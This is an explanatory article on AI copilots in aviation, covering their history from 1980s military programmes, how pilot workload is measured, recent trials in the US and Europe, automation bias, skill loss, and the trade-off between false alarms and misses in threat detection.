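# AI as a second pilot: workload, threat detection and the influence of its advice on the human pilot

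## What is an AI copilot, and how does it differ from an autopilot?

An AI copilot is software that informs, warns or advises a pilot while the pilot makes the decisions. It might find the right checklist for a fault, point out that fuel is going down faster than planned, or propose another airport when weather closes the destination. An autopilot, by contrast, moves the controls to hold a height, heading or route that the crew has chosen, whether or not the choice was a good one.

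Autopilots are almost as old as powered flight. AI copilots (also called AI assistants here) date back to military research in the 1980s. Developers are now testing a new generation based on machine learning, including language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language.

### How two pilots share the work

An airliner has a captain and a first officer, and on each flight one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, works through faults and watches the pilot flying. The two usually swap roles from one flight to the next, so captains spend much of their time monitoring first officers.

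Each pilot checks the other. When a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, one pilot sets it and the other confirms it aloud from the display. If the pilot flying lets the speed drop too low on the approach, the pilot monitoring calls it out. The pilot flying also hears the radio and can catch a clearance that the pilot monitoring misheard. These checks work because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. They don't help much when both pilots are wrong about where the aircraft is.

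Private pilots mostly fly without a second pilot watching, as do pilots of single-seat fighters. Under proposals for reduced-crew operations, airliners that now require two pilots at the controls would have only one for part or all of a flight.

Good crews do a lot of this work without talking. Hammer, Small and Zenyuh, who had worked on an early military assistant, noticed that experienced crews in two-seat combat aircraft spoke to each other only about once every 10 to 15 seconds (in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, workshop proceedings edited by Taylor and Reising, 1995). They concluded that each crew member must have some model of what the other is doing and why, and that software would need a similar model to be as useful as a human colleague. Much of the difficulty in building an AI copilot is giving it such a model.

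### Controlling, warning and advising

Some cockpit machines control the aircraft. Besides the autopilot, these include the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and the flight management system, which stores the route and steers the autopilot along it. Other machines only warn. A ground proximity system, for instance, compares the aircraft's height and rate of descent with set limits and sounds an alarm if it is approaching the ground too fast. A third kind, the adviser, helps the pilot judge a situation or choose what to do. These categories overlap somewhat. The collision-avoidance system on airliners warns of nearby traffic and then instructs the crew to climb or descend, which is a very narrow kind of advice.

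Gerlach and Onken, who built a cockpit assistant called CASSY at the German armed forces' university in Munich, gave a more useful account of the difference in the volume edited by Taylor and Reising. A flight management system calculates well but has no knowledge of the situation around it, so the crew must collect that knowledge, interpret it and type it in. CASSY kept a running description of the flight: the plan, the weather, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft, the controllers' instructions and a model of how pilots normally behave. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)*, a paper on a related German military assistant, makes a similar distinction. Conventional automation covers routine control and some rule-following, whereas a "cognitive" assistant also has to work out the crew's goals and interpret the situation in light of them.

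CASSY used the flight plan and a model of normal procedure to compute what the crew ought to be doing at each moment, then compared this with what the aircraft was doing. When the two differed by more than a set tolerance, it checked the deviation against a stored set of likely intentions, such as going around a thunderstorm or abandoning a landing, to tell whether the crew had made a mistake or changed their plan. If one of the intentions fitted, the software replanned the route to match. Otherwise it gave the crew a short spoken hint or warning. An autopilot doesn't need these functions because it works without inferring the crew's intentions.

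In June 1994 CASSY flew for eleven hours in a test aircraft, on trips from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover and back through ordinary German air traffic. Gerlach and Onken reported that wrong warnings were infrequent and never critical, and that the pilots thought most warnings justified. They gave no count of either and flew no comparison flights without the assistant, so this developer's account of a working system provides little evidence about whether crews flew better with it.

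### Four stages of help, and one failed engine

Most later writing on the subject uses the framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. An older framework by Sheridan and Verplank had a single ten-level scale, which makes it awkward to describe a machine that does most of the analysis and none of the acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer has to consider the pilot's workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill at every stage.

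Suppose a twin-engine airliner is climbing through 3,000 feet when its left engine loses power. The nose swings left and the climb slows. Sensors can help the pilot gather information by reading the speed, temperature, fuel flow and vibration of both engines and showing them side by side on one screen. If the software also highlights the falling numbers, it gives a *hint*, which draws attention to a fact without proposing an action.

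Software that helps with analysis goes further by combining the readings and reporting that the left engine has failed, not just a sensor. It might also calculate how steeply the aircraft can still climb and compare that with the hills ahead. The crew can usually check its conclusions against the raw numbers on the gauges.

The software then proposes that the crew shut down the left engine, level off at a safe height and land at an airport forty miles away, which has a longer runway than the one behind them. This is a *recommendation*, a specific option or action offered alone or with ranked alternatives. Checking it takes more effort than checking a diagnosis because the pilot has to reassess runway length, weather, weight and time while flying on one engine.

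At the last stage, a machine acts. Some airliners automatically apply rudder to counter the uneven thrust, and an autopilot can hold the new heading. The crew usually still shuts off fuel to an engine themselves, checking each other as before. One pilot puts a hand on the lever and waits for the other to confirm that it is the correct one.

An AI copilot works mainly in the first three stages and leaves the fourth to the pilot, or to an autopilot that the pilot commands. Early designers found this division hard to maintain. Hammer, Small and Zenyuh collected the principles that pilots wanted an assistant to follow: the pilot can override it at any time, it never seizes control, and the pilot can switch it off. They then tried to write these as rules that software could follow. "Never seize control" became "never, except to save the pilot's life". After more revisions, the rule let the assistant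 recover the aircraft if it was about to hit the ground and the recovery was beyond the pilot's physical and mental ability. Many real designs similarly advise the pilot and can take control only in narrow circumstances.

### The terms for what can go wrong

*Workload* is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the pilot can give. A pilot who is hand-flying through turbulence while writing down a new clearance has little attention left for the fuel gauges. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening around the aircraft, what it means and what is likely next. For example, a crew has it when they know that a storm lies across their route, is drifting toward their alternate airport and may close it before they arrive. Lower workload does not guarantee better awareness, because a machine that takes over the navigation can also leave the crew less sure of where they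 are.

*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. In the engine failure above, a pilot would show it by accepting a display that identifies the right engine as the failed one when the gauges indicate the left. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the oil quantity falls for twenty minutes and nobody looks because no alert sounds. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the same pilot shuts down the healthy right engine.

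*Overreliance* is following a system when one should not, such as accepting a recommended airport without noticing that its runway is too short for the aircraft's weight. *Underreliance* is ignoring a system when one should follow it, such as dismissing a genuine terrain warning because the same alarm had gone off falsely twice that week. Earlier laboratory work summarised by Hammer, Small and Zenyuh suggests how underreliance develops. People's trust in an automatic system rose slowly while it behaved predictably, dropped sharply after a fault, and recovered poorly if the fault persisted.

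Both habits can appear in the same population. Miller and Riley, also writing in the volume that Taylor and Reising edited, described experiments with a simple computer game in which players did two tasks at once and could hand one to the machine. Task difficulty, the machine's reliability and fatigue predicted whether players used the automation, but how busy they were did not. Individuals differed widely, and commercial pilots strongly tended to leave the automation on, even while it was failing. Because a simple game differs greatly from flying an aircraft, these results are a reason to study pilots' behaviour more closely but do not yet show how pilots use automation in flight.

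### Where the idea came from

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, set up the Pilot's Associate programme in 1985 and ran it with the Air Force. The "associate" was to be a network of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) gives its purpose as improving situation awareness by helping the pilot manage information and control the aircraft, so the ambition already went beyond advice. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, list the parts: one module to assess the outside world, another to assess the aircraft's own systems, a planner for immediate threats, a planner for the mission, and an interface connecting them all to the pilot. Lockheed led the air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft the air-to-ground one. In March 1988 Lockheed's system completed a simulated flight in which it handled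 a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised on evasive action. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a later history from the Good Science Project, reports that the system took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flying.

The system's speed caused little alarm at the time because everyone expected faster computers, which did arrive. Other problems were harder to solve. Its separate expert systems had different objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's team tackled this with a shared map of the pilot's plans and goals. The system also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead, an ability that a tactical adviser needs more than almost any other. By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not reach a standard Air Force cockpit. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza,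 the program's chief engineer and manager on the Air Force side, wrote that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design" (quoted by Good Science Project). They also lacked methods for proving that such a system was safe to use. The knowledge base was also laborious to build. Miller and Riley reported that adding a single tactical plan took about a week, until a learning program cut this to about an hour. They also doubted that any one general-purpose associate could suit pilots who differed as much as theirs did.

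The European projects, including CASSY, stayed in research. Britain's Mission Management Aid, a five-year programme for single-seat attack aircraft, began in 1988. Nine aircrew assessed it in a simulator just before the programme closed. They worried most about its handling of defensive measures and automatic weapon aiming, where a wrong output would do the most harm. France began its Copilote Electronique in 1986 for combat aircraft of about 2010. By 1994 its engineers were planning a ground simulation that did not have to run in real time. They explained that early prototypes had come quickly and looked promising, but without proper engineering methods nobody could turn them into software that an air force could maintain.

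The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for attack helicopters, got furthest. Its software inferred which tasks the two crew members were doing and rearranged their displays to suit, for instance by replacing navigation symbols with threat symbols when an enemy appeared. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) reports a simulator trial in which eight pilots, in four crews, flew long, realistic missions with the full system and with only its advanced sensors and automation, in balanced order. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it. The comparison was fair, but the sample was small and the pilots rated their own effort. The paper was also written by the system's developers, who had not yet finished analysing how well the crews performed. The pilots felt that the software sometimes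 misread their intentions and prepared for a fight when they meant to fly past, but all eight left its display functions switched on.

Flight tests on a prototype Apache followed in 1999, and Boeing (1999) announced "more than 91 successful sorties" without defining success. The next year Lopez reported in Flight International that the Army planned to fit the system in rebuilt Apaches, including a batch of 218 from 2007. According to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*, the results were going to Boeing's work on an unmanned combat aircraft, whose pilot sits on the ground.

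### Why an adviser must have influence

An assistant that changes none of a pilot's choices saves the pilot some time and perhaps provides some reassurance. It can improve those choices only by changing some of them, and it will sometimes be wrong when it does.

In an invented example, pilots deciding alone choose well in 90 of 100 diversions, which are landings at an airport other than the planned destination. An AI assistant has the better answer in 8 of the 10 they get wrong, but is wrong in 5 of the 90 they get right. Pilots who always follow it choose well 93 times, and pilots who can tell when it is right choose well 98 times. Always following it could still be worse than ignoring it, if the 8 corrected decisions would only have caused delays and one of the 5 spoiled ones flies an aircraft into a hillside. An assistant must influence the pilot to be useful, so the question is when that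 influence makes the pilot's decisions worse.

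## Does an AI assistant reduce the pilot's workload?

The recent trials of AI copilots in California and Europe appear to have produced only one published numerical comparison of pilot workload, and it found no difference. The best measured reduction is still the one that eight pilots reported in the US Army's helicopter trial in the 1990s. Nearly all developers of AI copilots promise to reduce workload, which is plausible because pilots under pressure spend a lot of their time looking things up.

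### How researchers measure workload

Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they infer it from pilots' reports, performance and physiological responses. Because each kind of evidence can mislead, *Mayday, Mayday!* (Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi, 2025) recommends combining pilots' own ratings with physiological measurements.

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the pilot rates six scales from 0 to 100 in steps of five:

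- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling and turning
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the pilot felt
- performance: how well the pilot thinks the task went, where 0 is perfect and 100 is failure
- effort: how hard the pilot had to work to get that result
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged the pilot felt

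The pilot then weights the six scales by comparing them in pairs. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the pilot picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the pilot picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the total, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

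In a hypothetical example, a pilot handles a hydraulic leak twice in a simulator, once with a paper checklist and once with an AI assistant that finds the procedure and suggests an airport.

| Scale | Weight | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 80 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 80 | 45 |
| Performance | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 3 | 70 | 50 |
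| Frustration | 1 | 45 | 35 |
| **Weighted total** | 15 | **67** | **55** |

The total workload score drops by 12 points, but mental demand rises because the pilot now has to judge a proposal that the AI worked out. Lower time pressure takes about 9 points off the total, and the higher mental demand adds about 3 back. This is worthwhile if the pilot has nothing else to think about, but may not be if a thunderstorm is closing in on the proposed airport. The total score is not enough to tell these situations apart.

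The questionnaire is also limited because pilots usually fill it in afterwards, from memory, and a single score combines quiet and busy periods. Pilots know which flight used the new equipment, which may bias their ratings. Still, the questionnaire does pick up expected differences. Gao (2024) had 57 commercially licensed pilots fly low-visibility approaches in different crew roles, and they reported more workload as the pilot flying than as a monitor. To measure workload during the flight, researchers can use the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, in which pilots rate their workload aloud from 1 to 5 when asked.

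A secondary task measures how much attention the pilot has left over from flying. For example, a researcher might ask the pilot to press a button whenever a small light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that flying is using up most of the pilot's capacity. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the extra task adds to the workload, and some pilots drop it when they get busy.

Eye trackers record where pilots look and for how long. They could show that a pilot spent much of an approach looking down at a tablet, which a questionnaire might miss. Pupils also widen with mental effort, but they respond to light too, and the light in a cockpit changes all the time.

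Physiological measures include brain activity, heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the gaps between heartbeats vary. A common measure of this, RMSSD, takes the difference between each gap and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Gaps of 800, 830 and 810 milliseconds differ by 30 and 20, which gives an RMSSD of about 25 milliseconds. The gaps usually become more even as mental demand rises, so a lower RMSSD usually goes with a higher workload. However, Troyer and colleagues warn that fatigue, anxiety, fitness, alcohol and noise can all shift it, so a low reading alone doesn't show that the job got harder.

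### Where an assistant could save effort

The simplest way an AI assistant could reduce workload is by finding the right procedure when a warning light comes on. Marc Schlichting, a doctoral student who worked on Stanford's assistant, told the university's news service that pilots normally flip through checklists and manuals, while software can scan these and return guidance within seconds. The gain probably varies a lot between aircraft. Airbus jets already display the checklist for many faults automatically, whereas the pilot of a small private aeroplane may have to look it up in a paper handbook. *LeRAAT* (2025), a paper on a language-model assistant that combines live simulator data, weather and aircraft manuals, likewise suggests that the benefit would be greatest in private and other non-airline flying, where pilots usually have less training. Professional pilots gave encouraging comments,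 but the project was a proof of concept and did not measure workload.

An assistant could also combine information that pilots now gather from different places. To choose a diversion airport, for example, a crew needs the weather, the wind, the runway lengths, the distances and the effect of the fault on the landing. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz argue in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* that software could gather and combine this information for pilots, which matters most when one pilot is alone with a failure. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) interviewed seven airline pilots before building their own assistant. According to *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), the pilots said that current systems describe technical faults in a way that takes too long to interpret in a critical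 situation. They also wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route.

DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) detects a malfunction, works out what the fault requires of a landing site, and rates nearby airports on distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. The pilot can open a page with the individual values to see why an airport scored badly.

An assistant could also help with routine tasks. While an aircraft taxis, a controller may read out a route with several turns and a holding point, and someone has to remember it. The assistant can follow the radio exchange and keep the clearance on a screen. It might prepare the arrival or contact a controller about a sick passenger. These tasks are easy, but they tend to come up while the pilot is doing something else.

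Each of these savings brings some new work, because the pilot has to ask the question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it. Only a trial with pilots can measure the net saving.

### The Learjet trial

The most realistic trial of a current assistant took place in a business jet at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Stanford's Intelligent Systems Laboratory built the assistant, which runs on an iPad and searches aircraft documents for passages relevant to the pilot's question. The team first tested it in a motion simulator, where they could stage failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Then 24 pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two specially written scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, the team wanted to know how the assistant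 affected workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of hard-to-interpret failures.

In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. No such paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the trial has not yet shown any effect on workload. The public has only a description of the experiment and some favourable remarks from people who worked on it. Captain Jorge Cervantes of the test team said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and "what follow-up questions they asked under pressure". Asking those questions takes time and attention, so it would be useful for the paper to report how many there were.

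The value of the result will depend partly on design details that Stanford Report does not give. If every pilot flew without the assistant first, practice could make the second flight easier. If one scenario was harder than the other, the researchers needed to pair each with the assistant equally often. The pilots were also unusual. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, describes them as test pilot students, who are learning to evaluate unfamiliar equipment. They may cope better with an awkward interface than most pilots, and may also be quicker to find fault with it.

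### The European trials

DLR finished LOKI, a four-year project, in June 2026. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that air traffic controllers working with software handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the current limit for a sector. The closing statement gives no workload figure for IPAS, the cockpit part of the project.

Troyer and colleagues tested IPAS with eight male professional pilots, all qualified on Airbus aircraft, who flew a basic cockpit simulator in crews of two. Each crew flew four flights of about 13 minutes, two with an engine failure and two with a fuel leak, and had IPAS on one flight of each kind. The pilots wore chest straps that recorded their heartbeats, and twice in each flight they rated their workload aloud from 1 to 5.

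While the crew chose where to land, the heart rate variability of the pilots flying averaged 28.18 milliseconds with IPAS and 28.34 without it. That difference is tiny compared with the spread between pilots, which was about 10 milliseconds. If IPAS had no effect on heart rate variability, a difference at least this large would still occur about nine times in ten (p = .89).

IPAS may still affect workload, because a study of eight pilots could detect only a very large effect. The heart measure also didn't track the pilots' own ratings. The correlation between the two was weak and not significant, and variability was slightly higher when pilots reported more load, the opposite of what would be expected. The emergencies were also fairly easy, with an average rating of 2.55 out of 5, which left limited room for an assistant to help.

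The order of the flights is the biggest problem. Crews always flew both flights without IPAS first, so they had already dealt with the same engine failure and the same fuel leak when they got the assistant. This should have made the later flights easier and biased the comparison in favour of IPAS. But the pilots had barely used the system before, and a new interface adds work. Troyer and colleagues acknowledge both effects, but their data can't separate them.

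Ternus tested a different version of IPAS, which watches the route during normal flight, with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots gave it a good score on a standard usability questionnaire, 75.49 out of 100, but a usable system doesn't necessarily reduce workload. The study compared more and less on-screen explanation, and every pilot had the assistant. The results therefore can't show whether pilots were less busy with it than without it.

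The European Union's air traffic research programme, SESAR, funds two larger projects. The first is DARWIN, whose partners include the avionics maker Honeywell, DLR and the aircraft maker Pipistrel. It aims to give one pilot with an assistant no more work than each pilot has in a full crew today. In May 2025 four test pilots made four flights in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia in Italy. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes how they acted out a drowsy pilot, an incapacitated pilot and a sick passenger. For the drowsy pilot, the software raised alerts and offered to take over tasks. For the incapacitated pilot, it went well beyond advice and started an emergency automatic landing.

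DLR's project page, *DARWIN*, states that the flight trials confirm that the system can reduce pilot workload, but gives no figure for the reduction. Four flights could show that the software runs in a real aircraft and reacts to staged events. They are weak evidence that it reduces workload, particularly without matching flights where the assistant was switched off.

A DARWIN simulator study in June and July 2025 had a much better design for this purpose. DLR (2025) put 19 commercial pilots through four situations, each with and without a display that lists the pending tasks and assigns them to the pilot or the machine. In one version, the pilot had to approve each reassignment of a task and could choose among several options when a decision came up. The other version reassigned tasks by itself and offered a single solution to accept or reject. DLR tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their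 workload and situation awareness. So far it has announced only that "initial results" show the display can support a lone pilot's work. It doesn't appear to have published the workload scores, or how they differed between the versions.

JARVIS is the second SESAR project, and its cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, comes from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. In the autumn of 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three scenarios in DLR's simulator, each with and without AIR-DA. AIR-DA assisted with controllers' instructions during taxi and take-off, decisions in the cruise and preparations for landing. Again the researchers recorded eye movements, workload and situation awareness. In November 2025 DLR said it would evaluate the data over the following weeks, but no results seem to have come out since. Together the DARWIN and JARVIS simulator studies had 40 places for pilots, so their data could do much to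 answer the workload question if the researchers publish it.

Other announcements add claims without measurements. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) quotes the project lead as saying that the study, in which 14 airline pilots tried DLR's "Virtual Co-Pilot" and a remote human copilot in a simulator, showed "great potential" for reducing workload. In October 2026 the Californian company Beacon AI announced that its assistant, Murdock, had flown 20 hours on three US Air Force refuelling tankers. *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that these were working aircraft, not test platforms. This is some evidence of how close such systems are to ordinary use, but not of how busy the crews were.

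### Help at the wrong moment

Research on earlier cockpit automation gives reason to doubt that more help means less work. In the 1980s Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then one of the most automated airliners. His 1989 report for NASA, *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft*, found that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. Part of the problem was that the automation reduced work during quiet phases of flight and added some during busy ones, which Wiener called "clumsy automation".

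The flight management system is an example of automation that can reduce work in quiet periods and add to it in busy ones. In the cruise it follows the stored route for hours and the crew has little to do. If a controller assigns a different runway ten minutes before landing, one pilot has to find the new arrival in the menus, enter it, and check that the route makes sense. That pilot is head down while the other flies, talks on the radio and looks out for traffic. With simpler equipment, the crew would have tuned a radio beacon and turned the aircraft. To avoid the extra work, some crews switched off the more advanced functions near the airport, where help would be most useful.

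An AI copilot could easily repeat the pattern of saving work when the crew has time to spare and adding it when they are busy. For example, it might summarize the destination weather well in mid-ocean, when the crew has an hour to read the reports anyway, but require a typed question during an engine fire. Speech may help, and Stanford's team now has a version that talks to pilots. But pilots would have to listen to it along with the controller, the other pilot and the alarms.

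DARWIN tries to address this problem with a task load monitor, which predicts how busy the pilot will be at each point along the route so that the system can move work away from the busiest points. *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*, the project's progress report on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, says that the monitor already predicts task load with a high degree of accuracy. It also says that the effects of multitasking under high demand, and of switching between unrelated tasks, still need research. Wiener's crews struggled in those conditions, so the monitor may be least reliable when pilots need it most.

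This is also why a single questionnaire at the end of a flight is a poor test of workload. If an assistant makes fifty quiet minutes slightly easier and five dangerous minutes much harder, a pilot asked for one overall score may well report an improvement.

### The cost of checking

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised a more basic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about factories and power plants. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave people with the rest, plus the new job of watching the machine. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator can't check it in real time by redoing its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Even that requires good knowledge of the process.

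Whether an AI copilot saves time can depend on how long its answers take to check. In an example with invented numbers, a pilot needs 90 seconds to find a procedure in the manual. The assistant answers in 10 seconds, and the pilot takes 30 seconds to check the answer. One answer in ten is wrong, in which case the pilot notices and does the full search. The average time is 10 + 30 + (0.1 × 90) = 49 seconds, a saving of nearly half. If checking takes 75 seconds, the average rises to 94 seconds, which is slower than using the manual alone.

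So the saving depends on the answer being much easier to check than to find. That is probably true of a checklist, since the pilot can compare its title with the warning on the panel. It is much less true of "divert to this airport", where a proper check repeats most of the work of the original decision. A pilot can also skip the check, which brings the time down to 10 seconds but means acting on wrong advice once in every ten questions. Low workload scores might therefore mean that the assistant was good or that pilots had stopped checking it, and a trial needs to include some wrong answers to tell which.

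Pilots working alone also make mistakes when they search under pressure, and they don't always check their own work. A fair comparison would count errors with and without the assistant, as well as the time taken.

### What pilots lose when they stop practising

Bainbridge also pointed out that people who only watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. They control the machine more clumsily and are slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. A machine usually hands back control when something odd has happened, so the person needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

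There is some evidence that airline pilots lose skills when they rely on automation, although the automation studied was not AI. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study didn't follow the same pilots over the years, so it can't prove that automation caused the problems.

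That result matters here because AI copilots take over thinking tasks. A pilot who always lets the software find the procedure and interpret the fault will get less practice at both. The effect on emergency skills may be small, because serious failures are rare and pilots already do most of their emergency practice in simulators, where an airline could switch the assistant off. Daily habits, such as building a picture of the weather or keeping a rough idea of the nearest usable runway, seem more at risk. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular spells of manual control, which for pilots might mean planning some diversions unaided. Nobody has yet measured whether AI copilots weaken these habits, and short trials can't show it. In the study by Troyer and colleagues, each pilot used the assistant for less than half an hour.

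## Can it catch threats that the pilot misses?

For about fifty years, cockpit machines have caught threats that pilots miss, and the best example is ground-proximity warning. The evidence for AI copilots is much thinner. It consists mainly of a small simulator experiment and a drone test at MIT, a military prototype that had not been formally tested with pilots as of 2024, and a camera system still awaiting approval in late 2025.

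### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector uses its sensor data to score how likely a threat is, and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a camera system scores each speck in its view from 0 to 1, and gives a distant aircraft 0.6 and a smudge on the windscreen 0.5. With the threshold at 0.4, the pilot gets a warning about both, and at 0.7 about neither. A threshold of 0.55 separates them, but on a hazy day the same aircraft might score only 0.4, less than the smudge, so no threshold works every time.

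Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires better sensors or better software. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of this problem, measures a detector's underlying ability by d′ ("d-prime"), which is the gap between the average score of a threat and the average score of a harmless object, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it as

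d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0. If d′ is 3, a designer who accepts a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects will detect about 75% of threats. Accepting false alarms on 10% raises detection to about 96%.

*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) describes an AI assistant that suggested corrections while people used a joystick to balance a simulated upside-down pendulum. Its crash predictor gave many false positives, so the researchers had the assistant make a suggestion whenever the pendulum was more than 15 degrees from its balance point, but otherwise only when the pendulum was more than 12 degrees away and the predicted chance of a crash was above 0.8. The 15-degree rule covers crashes that the predictor misses, but the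 warning comes later.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

If one check in every 1,000 involves a real threat, 100,000 checks would include about 100 threats and 99,900 harmless cases. A system that detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless checks would, on average, raise 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, although it is right on 99% of checks.

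Here are three thresholds for a system of about this ability, over 100,000 checks that include 100 real threats. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Threats detected | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 200 | 32% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 10 | 89% |

The low threshold looks best when a miss can kill everyone on board, but only if pilots will act on the 99 real alarms after hearing 999 false ones.

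Some real threats are much rarer than one in 1,000 checks. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Preventing mid-air collisions* (2026) reports an average of six fatal collisions and 13 deaths a year in European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) member countries. Close calls are more common, and warnings help with those too. But a system that checked the sky once a second with a 1% false-alarm rate would give 36 false alarms an hour. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a threat to persist over several checks, but this delays the warning.

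### What imperfect alerts do to people

False alarms teach pilots to ignore the system, or to double-check it before they act. Misses do the most harm to pilots who have stopped looking for themselves. Researchers call the response to an alarm *compliance* and trust in the system's silence *reliance*. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), people flew a simulated drone with alerts that were right 60% of the time. They spent less time on their other task, watching the ground, when the alerts tended to miss problems, and were slower to attend to the problem when the alerts tended to be false.

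Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured both effects more precisely. In their experiment, 32 students at the University of Illinois tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range, which counted as a failure, in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials.

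Students working alone took 0.82 seconds on average to respond to a failure, and those with a perfect alarm took 0.42 seconds. Students whose alarm missed many failures took 0.88 seconds, about the same as those with no alarm. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms took 1.91 seconds, and they were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from normal readings (d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

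The false alarms also made students rely less on the alarm. Because it never missed a failure, they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But even during silent periods they tracked worse than the unaided group, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think that false alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is faulty.

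The experiment probably understates the danger of misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, so the group with many misses watched the gauge closely. When the alarm was wrongly silent, they went along with it only 5% of the time. A pilot whose warning system has worked for years has much less reason to check. The participants also weren't pilots, and failures are rarer in a real cockpit than they were in the experiment.

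Some evidence also supports tolerating false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of alerts on a cockpit traffic display, supported a setting with about four false alarms for every miss. Dixon's students had 32 false alarms and no misses, which is far more extreme. The type of false alarm may also matter, because a warning about an aircraft that passes fairly close is easier to forgive than one about nothing.

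### How reliable an aid has to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007). People did better with an aid than without one if the aid was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it was right less often. The aid's reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check it.

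An aid can make matters worse if people rely on it when they should ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when ignoring it would serve them better. A busy pilot is probably more prone to this overreliance.

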